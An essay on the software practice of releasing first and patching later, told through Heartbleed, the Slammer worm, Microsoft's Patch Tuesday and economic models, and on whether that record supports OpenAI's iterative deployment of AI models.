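# Releasing software first and patching it later, as a precedent for deploying AI models

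## How software is repaired after release, and how a language model differs

For decades, software companies have released programs with defects, some of them known, and repaired them later with patches, which are updates that fix defects in a product already in use. This practice is called ship-then-patch, and companies kept to it largely because releasing early was profitable. AI developers have since adopted part of the practice, and some defend it under the name iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public partly to learn from their use.

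How far the software record supports releasing AI models first and patching them later depends on what a repair involves. A software repair can be very small, and one of the best-documented is a few lines of code.

### A missing length check

Web servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, and in 2014 a large share of them used a free code library called OpenSSL to do this. TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL never checked the stated length against the length of the message it received. Someone could send three letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and get back the three letters followed by the next 59,997 bytes in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private encryption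 keys.

Heartbleed was a vulnerability, a defect in software that an attacker can exploit. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that it initially exposed between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular on the web.

The faulty code had been in public use since March 2012. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the error on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its own servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the same error independently the next day. The public was deliberately not told until 7 April. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a vulnerability privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix is available or an agreed period has passed. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, a centre in the United States that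 mediates such reports, describes the timing as something the two sides negotiate. Vulnerabilities are kept secret at first because announcing one without a remedy helps attackers more than anyone else.

The patch, dated 5 April, is Henson (2014), *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*. It adds the comparison that the original code lacked. The new lines add up one byte for the message type, two for the length field, the claimed length of the message and 16 bytes of padding. If the total is larger than what arrived, the server discards the request. The request above that overstated its length totals 60,019 bytes, but the server received only 22, so it is discarded. A three-letter request that states its length correctly totals 22 bytes, the same as the number received, and goes through. Henson had to put the check into two files because OpenSSL contained two nearly identical copies of the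 function.

A careful programmer would also have added a regression test to the Heartbleed patch, which had none. A regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it, and a regression test is a small program that automatically checks, after every later change, that an old fault has not come back. Bland (2014) later wrote one in *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture*. The test sends 26 characters but claims to send 1,024. The faulty versions return 1,024 characters and the repaired version returns none, and anyone who runs the test gets the same result. OpenSSL later added an adapted version of the test to its code.

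The project released the repaired version, 1.0.1g, on 7 April. OpenSSL (2014) advised users to upgrade or, if they could not do so immediately, to rebuild the library without the heartbeat. Rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version, was also conceivable, since the older 1.0.0 series did not have the defect. But users would have lost support for the newer versions of TLS, which had arrived in the same release as the heartbeat.

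Thousands of separate operators then had to install the patch. Dumitraș (2014) cites a measurement that puts the first attempted attacks 21.5 hours after the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues found that the top 100 sites were all repaired within 48 hours, but lower-ranked sites took longer. Of the encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5 percent were still vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1 percent on 4 June, with most of the progress in the first two weeks. Negligence explains only part of the delay. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists ordinary reasons, such as waiting for a scheduled outage or having to test the patch against other software first. Some operators apparently just needed to be told. When Durumeric and colleagues wrote to a group that had not yet patched, patching in that group rose by 47 percent relative to operators they had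 not yet contacted.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word fragment comes next. The code that runs it is ordinary software and can have ordinary bugs, but the model's predictions depend on its weights, an enormous set of numbers produced by training rather than written by programmers. In the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable.

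A model at this stage can continue almost any text, including much that its developer would rather it didn't. Post-training, the later training stages that shape a model's behaviour, uses examples of good answers and reward signals, which are scores that human raters or other programs assign to the model's answers. It adjusts the weights again to make answers that score well more likely.

When a language model gives someone instructions for breaking into a car, the answer comes from the same weights as all its useful answers, and there is no line of code where a programmer forgot a check. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) starts from the point that data shape a model, so an engineer can rarely trace a problem to one local mistake and correct it there.

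A model can do harm without an attacker, for instance by treating one group of people worse than another, and the definition of a vulnerability excludes such cases. The term "flaw" covers any unwanted behaviour in an AI model, whether or not an attacker is involved. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the term in a slightly narrower sense, for unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. The paper also describes a difficulty that Bland did not face with his test. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is almost useless, while a report of a method that reliably gets spam past the filter is very useful. Language models add to this difficulty by varying their answers to the same question. A test of a model usually yields a rate, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

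### Where a developer can intervene

After release, a developer can act in six places. The times given here are rough and depend heavily on how much testing the company does before releasing a change.

The most fundamental way to repair a language model is to change its weights. Retraining a large model from scratch takes months and is very expensive. Lohn and Hoffman recount that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but left it alone because it did not think the bug was worth the estimated $4.6 million for retraining. Developers more often do another round of post-training on the existing weights, which can take days or weeks. This changes how the model tends to behave, but because every behaviour depends on the same weights, it can also change behaviours that nobody meant to alter.

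The system prompt is much easier to change than the weights. It consists of plain-language instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and an engineer can rewrite it in minutes while leaving the weights as they are. The model will mostly follow the new instructions, though a persistent user may get it to depart from them.

Many developers also run a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that blocks harmful requests or answers. It takes minutes to change the score at which the classifier blocks, but more like days or weeks to train it to recognise a new kind of request. A stricter setting usually lets through fewer jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent) but causes more over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests).

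Access limits govern who may use the model, how much, and with which tools. A company can tighten them within hours. This leaves the model unchanged but means fewer people can use it to do harm. Rolling back to an earlier version also takes hours, if the company still has that version ready to run, but it brings back that version's flaws. Withdrawal takes the model out of service altogether. It is technically about as fast as any other option, but every customer who has built a product on the model loses it at once.

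Souppaya and Scarfone observe that in ordinary software, only a patch, an update or an upgrade can completely remove a vulnerability without also removing functionality. By that standard, only new training could fully repair a model. System prompts, classifiers and access limits make the flaw harder to reach but do not remove it.

### Five conditions for repair after release

Repair after release works only if five conditions hold. Each has held in some software cases and failed in others.

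1. Someone must notice the flaw. In September 2012 Apple shipped a version of its phone software in which a single duplicated line, "goto fail", skipped the last step in checking a server's identity. Encrypted connections appeared to work normally, and Bland counts seventeen months before Apple fixed it.
2. Someone must find the cause. With Heartbleed this was easy once Mehta had seen the problem: the program copied a block of memory and took its length from a stranger's message.
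3. The fix must hold without new damage. The first patch for Shellshock, a vulnerability from September 2014 in a widely used command program called Bash, turned out to be incomplete, and more had to follow within days. A fix can also hold and still cost something. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in computer processors, whose fixes made the machines slower. For AI models the two authors expected partial fixes to be the normal case, an expectation that later experiments on learned behaviour can check.
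4. The fix must reach every copy. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of device and software package with the Heartbleed defect, among them printers, security cameras and a point-of-sale system for pizza shops. Few people think of updating a printer. In July 2019, more than five years after the patch, a search of internet-connected devices still turned up 91,063 vulnerable ones.
5. The harm done meanwhile must be bearable. On 8 April 2014, one day after the Heartbleed announcement, an intruder took the social insurance numbers of 900 people from Canada's tax agency within six hours. The patch could stop further leaks, but it could not bring back what had already leaked. Sites that might have lost their private keys needed new ones, and of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only about 10 percent replaced their certificates (the digital documents that vouch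 for a site's key) within a month. One in seven of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

The fifth condition is a judgement about stakes more than about engineering. Most people would probably say the harm from Heartbleed was bearable, if unpleasant. When the harm would not be bearable, the argument about safety has to come before release. In industries such as nuclear power, the operator has to make a safety case before putting a system to a stated use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use.

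The same five conditions are the test for every case below, from the worms that hit Microsoft software in 2003 to the AI models that companies withdrew or paused in 2026.

Software bugs are often harder to find and understand than the comparison so far suggests. Heartbleed was easy to understand once someone had found it, but some bugs appear only when two parts of a program run in a particular order, and vanish when an engineer tries to reproduce them. Even simple bugs can be hard to notice. A reviewer read the heartbeat code before it went into OpenSSL and missed the bug, which then stayed in publicly available code for two years. The scanner that Durumeric and colleagues used to search for Heartbleed also had a bug. When a test timed out, the scanner recorded the server as safe. From repeated scans, they estimated that this had mislabelled between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of hosts.

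The other qualification favours AI. Most people use a language model that runs on the developer's servers, so a change there reaches all of them at once. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* distinguishes the vendor, who makes the patch, from the deployer, who has to install it, and notes that a cloud provider may be both. A hosted model therefore meets the fourth condition almost automatically, and has no counterpart to the printers that remain unpatched.

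Hosting helps much less with the fifth condition. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had a memory leak in 2017. It ran the faulty code on its own machines and could correct it centrally, but by then the leak had occurred more than 18 million times, by its own figures, and search engines had stored some of the leaked data. Hosting also makes outside checking harder. As Cattell and colleagues note, users of a hosted model generally cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer has changed it, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem. Open-weight models lose the advantage of hosting entirely, because the developer has published the weights and anyone can keep and run a copy. The developer can publish better weights later but cannot replace the copies that people already hold.

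## Microsoft and the monthly patch: why releasing early paid

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, sent all full-time employees a memo with the subject line "Trustworthy computing". The Register published the full text in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that Microsoft had attracted users by adding features, but that when adding features now conflicted with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone.

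Most of the memo's practical steps were about writing software with fewer defects. Microsoft was training all its developers in secure coding, one product team had just searched its whole product for security problems, and the Windows division was to do the same. The memo mentioned repair only briefly, saying that customers should get fixes automatically. Gates's example of good practice was a change to the Outlook email program that stopped malicious attachments from launching by themselves. The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation.

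A year and ten days after the memo, a worm showed how far Microsoft was from automatic repair.

### A patch that was six months old

SQL Server is Microsoft's database program for organisations. The 2000 version let several copies of the program run on one machine, each listening on its own port (a numbered channel for network traffic). A lookup service gave other computers the port number for each copy. Two functions in this service copied incoming requests into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that they would fit. A request that was too long overwrote the neighbouring memory, and a carefully written one could make the server run the sender's code.

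David Litchfield, of Next Generation Security Software, found the problem and reported it privately. CERT/CC recorded that Microsoft learned of it on 31 May 2002, and Microsoft (2002) published a patch and a bulletin on 24 July. The patch limited the size of the input, the same kind of repair as the one for Heartbleed.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The worm that exploited this vulnerability, Slammer (also called Sapphire), started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, 185 days after Microsoft released the patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* from traffic reaching networks they monitored. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, which is roughly 130-fold growth in a minute.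 Code Red, a worm from 2001, took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Slammer spread this fast because the whole worm was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. An infected machine sent that packet to a random address and went straight on to the next, whereas a machine infected with Code Red had to open a connection to each new target and spent most of its time waiting for answers. Early on, each machine infected with Slammer tried an average of about 4,000 addresses per second. After three minutes the infected machines were together trying 55 million addresses per second, and the resulting congestion began to slow the worm down.

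Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They call this a lower bound because two bugs in the worm's random address generator meant that many copies could never reach the networks the researchers were watching.

Slammer did its damage through traffic alone, since it contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of the data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington. Administrators reacted quickly, and within an hour many networks were blocking the port that the worm used, but by then it had already infected almost every machine it could. Blocking the port also caused unusually little disruption, because hardly any important traffic used it. If the worm had come in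 through the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

### Why the patch had not arrived

The repair started well but failed at delivery, the fourth of the five conditions. Litchfield had noticed the vulnerability, the cause was a missing length check, and the patch stopped the worm on any machine where it was properly installed.

The patch was laborious to install. Vaas (2003) reported in *Laborious Updates Leave SQL Databases Unpatched* that administrators had to stop each copy of the database by hand, rename or remove some files, and paste new ones into several folders. They could not write a script to do this. The director of computer services at one University of Minnesota campus told Vaas that this was the main reason his staff had not installed the patch. In November 2002 Microsoft produced a version that installed itself, but gave it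 only to customers who contacted its support service. Some of Microsoft's own database servers also lacked the patch. A spokeswoman said the company had left some unpatched on purpose, to test customers' configurations, and others through oversight or lack of time.

Many owners did not know they had anything to patch. Microsoft also supplied a smaller version of the database, the Microsoft Desktop Engine, for use inside other programs, and it had the same defect. CSO, a magazine for corporate security managers, reported in 2003 that about 130 products from other companies contained the Desktop Engine, which ran in the background where few administrators would notice it. At one Boston hospital, staff had patched the database servers, but the worm got in through the Desktop Engine.

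Waiting to install a patch was sometimes reasonable. Some financial institutions required six weeks of regression testing before any patch went live, and suppliers of other software could take months to confirm that a patch did not break their products. Covenant Health Care, a group of six hospitals, preferred to wait until Microsoft bundled its fixes into a larger, certified update. Its doctors went back to using paper when Slammer knocked out its network.

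The third condition, that the fix must hold, was met less fully than it first appears. On 30 October 2002 Microsoft released an unrelated SQL Server update to repair a memory leak. The update contained an old copy of the file that the July patch had repaired, so installing it could undo the patch and leave a server as exposed as before. An administrator who installed every update in order of release could therefore end up vulnerable. Microsoft clarified the correct order in its bulletin on 31 January 2003, six days after the worm struck.

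Slammer seems to have spread mainly because servers had not received the July patch, and the October update made matters worse by undoing the patch on others. CSO's conclusion that patching no longer worked and that nothing could have stopped Slammer seems too strong. The July patch protected any server where it was installed and no later update had undone it, and the magazine doesn't estimate how many servers the October update exposed again.

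The obvious remedy was to make the patch easier to install, and Microsoft (2003) announced in a statement updated on 28 January that it had released the patch again with an installer. It also recommended Service Pack 3, a large bundle of updates released only days before the worm. The bundle protected against Slammer, but it stopped at least one company's accounting software from running. Directions on Microsoft's *SQL Server Updated Against Slammer* (2003) describes a revised bundle, 3a, which fixed technical problems that some customers had after installing the first.

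### One day a month

Another worm, Blaster, hit Windows machines in August 2003. On 9 October Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, told a conference in New Orleans that the company would release patches at most once a month, except in emergencies, instead of every Wednesday. He explained that customers felt they had to drop everything to install each new patch, according to InternetNews' *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*.

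In the same announcement, Microsoft (2003) also promised that all new patches would allow rollback and that installing patches would require 30 percent fewer restarts. Windows 2000 and the products of its generation would need only two kinds of patch installer, whereas CSO had counted eight patching mechanisms across the company. Microsoft also planned new protections for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 that would make an attack harder even on a machine without the relevant patch, conceding that some patches would always arrive too late.

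Under a monthly schedule, Microsoft holds a finished patch for about two weeks on average, and for almost a month if the patch is ready the day after a release. That delay is short compared with the 185 days during which customers had failed to install the Slammer patch. If a fixed date lets administrators book testers and schedule an outage in advance, customers can install patches sooner and save far more time than the delay adds. Waiting also makes sense for security, because attackers can compare a patched file with the old one to work out what the defect was, so publishing a patch when nobody is ready to install it mostly helps attackers.

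The first monthly release, in mid-October, listed five vulnerabilities in Windows and two in Exchange, Microsoft's email server (Microsoft, 2003). *7 Microsoft Security Bulletins Updated* (Bekker, 2003) reports that Microsoft revised all seven bulletins within about a week. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting a web address. But one Windows patch had broken other companies' programs on thirteen language versions of Windows 2000, and one Exchange patch had left out some language versions.

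The schedule made patches easier to install but did not obviously improve their quality. Microsoft kept it anyway. Administrators came to call the second Tuesday of each month Patch Tuesday, and Adobe, SAP and Oracle later timed their own releases to match.

### One patch for any number of copies

Microsoft could afford to test its products for longer before selling them. It didn't, partly because no amount of testing would have removed all the defects. CSO put the usual rate at 10 to 20 errors per thousand lines of code and the size of Windows XP at 45 million lines, which would mean 450,000 to 900,000 errors.

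Most software errors never hurt anyone. Peter Tippett, the chief technologist of the security company TruSecure, told CSO that only about 2 percent of vulnerabilities lead to attacks, based on twelve years of data. His company sold advice on which patches to ignore, so he had an interest in a low number. A hospital's security administrator objected that twelve years of old data were of little use for judging kinds of attack that had existed for only two. Even if the true share is several times higher, a vendor that removed every vulnerability before release would spend most of its effort on ones that attackers would never use. Releasing the product lets the vendor learn which vulnerabilities matter, but the first people attacked are harmed in the process.

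*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents an economic model of a software company choosing when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Releasing early brings in revenue sooner but means that the product has more bugs. Once the company has written a patch, sending it to another customer costs practically nothing. A larger market therefore spreads the cost of the patch over more sales, which makes it more attractive to release early with more bugs and repair them later.

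Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can release a program now or test it for another three months. Releasing now earns an extra $5 of profit per copy, but the defects cost the company $1 per copy in support calls and annoyed customers, and writing the patch costs $2 million. The company therefore gains $4 per copy minus the $2 million, so releasing early is more profitable if it sells more than 500,000 copies. If it sells 5 million, it gains $18 million.

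If the product were a kitchen appliance, each repair would require a part and a technician, at a cost of $10 per appliance. The company would earn $5 and lose $11 on each one, leaving it $6 worse off per appliance whether it sold a thousand or ten million, so releasing early would never pay. Arora and colleagues find the same contrast in their model, in which market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. They also find that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist in physical goods but invests more in supporting it afterwards.

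The model's most surprising result is that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One might expect it to release too early, since its customers have nowhere else to go. The reason is probably market size again. A monopolist keeps its price high and so sells fewer copies than society would want, which makes a patch more expensive per copy. It also collects only part of what users gain from having the program sooner, and many users would gain more from a buggy program today, with patches to follow, than from a cleaner one next year.

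Competition pushes the other way, toward earlier release. In an earlier working paper of the same name, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model two competing companies and find that the one whose product is worth more to customers always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts out with more bugs, but the company makes up for them by releasing sooner and spending more on patches. The paper also finds that patching and early release reinforce each other, so a company that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier. Some of the benefit of better patching is therefore offset by more bugs at release. AI developers also compete with one another, so the same may apply when they cite their ability to fix problems quickly as a reason why an early release is safe.

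*Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 paper that extends this line of research, compares a vendor that hosts its own software with one whose customers install the software themselves. In the paper's model, the hosting vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the costs when something breaks. It also earns a higher profit than the other vendor.

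The paper does not treat this as clearly bad for society, because the number of defects left after patching, though higher than with installed software, may still be lower than the socially efficient number. But the result qualifies the advantage of hosted AI models. The central control that makes a flaw easier to correct may also make it more profitable to release a model with the flaw and leave it unfixed.

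These results are about idealised companies and depend on the economists' assumptions. They show that shipping software and patching it later can be rational, and even good for customers, but not how many bugs Microsoft should have left in SQL Server. In related empirical work, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) presents evidence that competition affects how long vendors take to patch, but that is a narrower question than whether they released the product too early.

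### When a fix needs fixing

Slammer's history shows that one patch may not be enough, although the made-up example assumed it was. CSO collected worse cases. A patch for an obscure defect in an encryption program introduced a serious vulnerability, which attackers quickly exploited. A Microsoft patch from April 2003 slowed some Windows XP machines by roughly 90 percent, and the fix took another month.

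Suppose each fix has a probability q of creating a new flaw that needs its own fix. The company always needs the first fix, needs a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The average number of fixes is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). At $2 million per fix, the average repair bill is $2 million divided by (1 − q).

Customers also keep running into flaws while the company makes repeated repairs. If each round adds $1 per copy to the company's defect costs, the profit from releasing early also shrinks. The table shows the number of copies above which early release pays, first when only repair costs grow and then when defect costs grow too.

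| Chance that a fix creates a new flaw (q) | Average number of fixes | Copies needed if only the repair bill grows | Copies needed if defect costs grow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 625,000 | about 667,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000,000 | about 1,333,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2,500,000 | early release never pays |

A moderate q only slightly weakens the case for releasing early. Even if one fix in five creates a new flaw (q = 0.2), the company needs at most a third more customers. The case fails near the bottom of the table. At q = 0.8 the company expects five rounds of repair, which use up the whole $5 it earned by being early, and no number of customers can make up for that.

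For a missing length check, q is presumably low, because the patch touches a few lines and a programmer can usually work out what else depends on them. It is probably higher when a developer repairs a language model by training its shared weights further, though experiments would have to measure how much higher. A developer that reasons from the software record implicitly assumes that q is about the same for both.

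### When strangers bear the cost

The example also left out losses to anyone other than the company and its customers. Slammer delayed passengers' flights and kept people from getting cash that weekend, and these people had probably never bought a copy of SQL Server.

Suppose each copy released early causes an average of $3 of harm to people outside the sale. The company still gains $4 per copy before paying for the patch, so its threshold stays at 500,000 copies. Counting everyone, the gain is only $1 per copy, and early release becomes worthwhile only above 2 million. Anywhere between those two numbers the company profits from a release that makes people worse off overall. If the harm to outsiders is $4 or more per copy, early release is never worthwhile overall, though the company's own sum looks exactly as good as before. (This leaves out what customers gain from using the program a quarter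 earlier, which would count in favour of releasing.)

The surprising result that a monopolist releases software too late depends largely on whose gains and losses are counted. Economists normally judge what is socially best in such a model by adding up the gains of sellers and buyers. If outsiders bear large losses, the monopolist may be releasing too early.

An average of $3 per copy is also a simplification, because the harm need not grow in step with sales. A single machine infected with Slammer could fill a whole office's internet connection, which also affected people there who didn't use SQL Server. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far worse if the worm had attacked a more widespread vulnerability. A large market lowers the cost of each patch per copy, but it also gives a worm more machines to infect. Small markets were no longer safe either, because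 the researchers estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. People had previously assumed that a worm would struggle to find its targets if there were that few.

### Who pays for defects

In 2003, customers bore most of the cost of releasing software early and patching it later. They paid to test and install patches, and for the damage when they didn't install them in time. Mykolas Rambus, the chief information officer of a financial company, complained to CSO magazine that patching was the vendors' responsibility but customers were bearing the costs.

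Contracts are one reason for this. Software licences commonly offer the program "as is" and exclude or cap the vendor's liability for damage. Microsoft's bulletin on the SQL Server vulnerability ends with a similar disclaimer, though it covers the technical information in Microsoft's support articles, not the program. It excludes all warranties and liability for all damages, including lost profits, even if someone had warned Microsoft that they were possible. People outside the sale had not agreed to a licence, but they also had no contract to claim under.

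The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will soon change part of this. It replaces a law from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product, including software that runs on the vendor's servers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot use licence terms to escape this liability.

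Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and this was within the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers have no general duty to supply updates, but one that fails to supply a necessary update may have to pay for the resulting harm.

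In the made-up example, this makes some of the $3 of harm to strangers a cost to the company, but only some, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and excludes purely financial losses and property used only for business. It would probably not cover most of the harm Slammer did, from cancelled flights to idle cash machines. Microsoft could also have argued that the missing patch was beyond its control, since the directive's recitals say this of a case where an owner does not install an update that the manufacturer has supplied. It is less clear whether a court would accept that argument for a patch that owners had to paste into several folders by hand.

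## How OpenAI came to release models in order to learn from use

Releasing early and patching later was profitable for Microsoft. AI developers do much the same, but they may have come to the practice in a different way. OpenAI is a good company to test this on because it has publicly explained its release decisions since 2019. Its first famous release decision was to withhold a model.

### GPT-2 in four stages

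On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no product on sale, announced a language model called GPT-2. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

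OpenAI called delaying the model's release an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is an older name for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers usually keep a software flaw secret until it can be patched. OpenAI also pointed to cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields that had long debated when to publish dangerous knowledge. So it was borrowing from software from the start, but it borrowed the secrecy rather than the practice of releasing first and patching later. The analogy was loose because the danger came from the model working as OpenAI had built it to, so there was no patch to wait for. The delay could only give people time to prepare, and probably not much, since OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model.

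In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2 and checking the effects after each one. MIT Technology Review described this in August as a change from the company's February position. The versions had 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI gave selected research groups early access to the larger versions to study how people might misuse them or detect their output.

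The staged release of GPT-2 produced evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cited an experiment by Cornell researchers in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. It also estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, while existing ones reached only the low to mid-90s.

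OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported in November that the company's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for a detector working alone. The company published the model anyway, noting that readers had found the full version only marginally more convincing than the previous one (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72) and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

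Each stage added a larger model and did not repair an earlier one. OpenAI published the weights every time, so it could not have recalled any of the models. Staged release was therefore very different from releasing software and patching it later, because its purpose was to let OpenAI check for problems before taking a step it could not undo.

### From published weights to a hosted product

In June 2020, OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to a model and get the answer back. The weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, so the company could now fix problems after release. It could watch how people used the model, cut off abusers and change the safeguards for everyone.

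OpenAI started with a private beta of GPT-3, a trial for invited users, and reviewed what customers wanted to build. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned in two years. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation. It then stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it hadn't foreseen or hadn't expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long texts, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

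OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a free "research preview" and listed its known flaws in the announcement (OpenAI, 2022). The model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, could fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. Under the heading "Iterative deployment", OpenAI promised regular updates and asked users to report problems it didn't know about. Most of this could also describe a beta version of ordinary software. But OpenAI also said the wrong answers would be hard to fix, because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI therefore knew at release that this fix did not meet the third condition, which is that a fix causes no new damage.

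Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the practice a stated policy in OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman argued that OpenAI should release successively stronger models and learn from each, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". He argued that this would also let people and governments adapt while the stakes were still relatively low. He said OpenAI would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance if its releases were accelerating an unsafe race.

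OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued more bluntly against relying on tests, saying that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". But OpenAI had also waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, and it said later models might need longer. It wanted effective governance worldwide so that no developer would cut corners to get ahead.

By 2025 OpenAI was describing its past differently. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AGI arrives in one sudden leap, and developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated care, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of steadily better systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI may have softened the passage about GPT-2 after publishing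 it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate", while OpenAI's page now calls it "outsized".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account. He had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release, and said that it was already iterative deployment and that nobody had based it on expecting a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 announcement mostly supports him. It cites fake news, spam and similar abuse as the reasons for withholding the model and does not mention a leap to AGI. However, OpenAI did not adopt the staged release until three months after it decided to withhold the model. Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the new account treated concerns as alarmist, so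 that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

### What OpenAI took from software

The clearest sign that OpenAI borrowed from software practice is a footnote crediting earlier research on applying bug bounties to harmful algorithms. A bug bounty is a reward that a software vendor pays to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The footnote accompanied a contest that OpenAI ran when it released ChatGPT, with prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback on the model's answers.

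Other OpenAI practices also resemble those of software developers. OpenAI's staff held retrospective reviews of safety incidents, which software engineers call post-mortems. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* advises developers to document known weaknesses and vulnerabilities, much as release notes list known issues. In a 2025 post about Sora, OpenAI's video app, Altman told users to expect "some missteps" and promised to try to fix them "very quickly".

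*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits well beyond OpenAI. In a common loop, developers log the errors that users run into, retrain the model on those or similar cases and release it again, much as software teams respond to incidents. Developers also tend to expect the backlog of errors to shrink after launch, as it often does in software projects. This is a position paper without a survey of companies, so it doesn't show how widespread the loop is.

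Version numbers are weaker evidence, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 as a new model, even though the name suggests an update to GPT-3.5. Slogans are also weak evidence, because OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements, ChatGPT launch post and main statements of doctrine use neither the long-standing open-source advice to "release early, release often" nor Facebook's former motto, "move fast and break things".

All this is good evidence of where OpenAI got its methods for handling defects, but much weaker evidence of why the company releases early, because any online service with millions of users needs error reports and incident reviews, even if it was tested for years before release.

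OpenAI's history is also evidence against the idea that it simply inherited the practice of releasing first from Silicon Valley. Silicon Valley's habits were much the same in 2019 as in 2022, yet in 2019 OpenAI held back a model far weaker than ChatGPT. With its API in 2020, OpenAI acquired customers and started keeping its models' weights on its own servers. Either change could explain why it became more willing to release models, but because they happened together, we can't tell their effects apart from this history.

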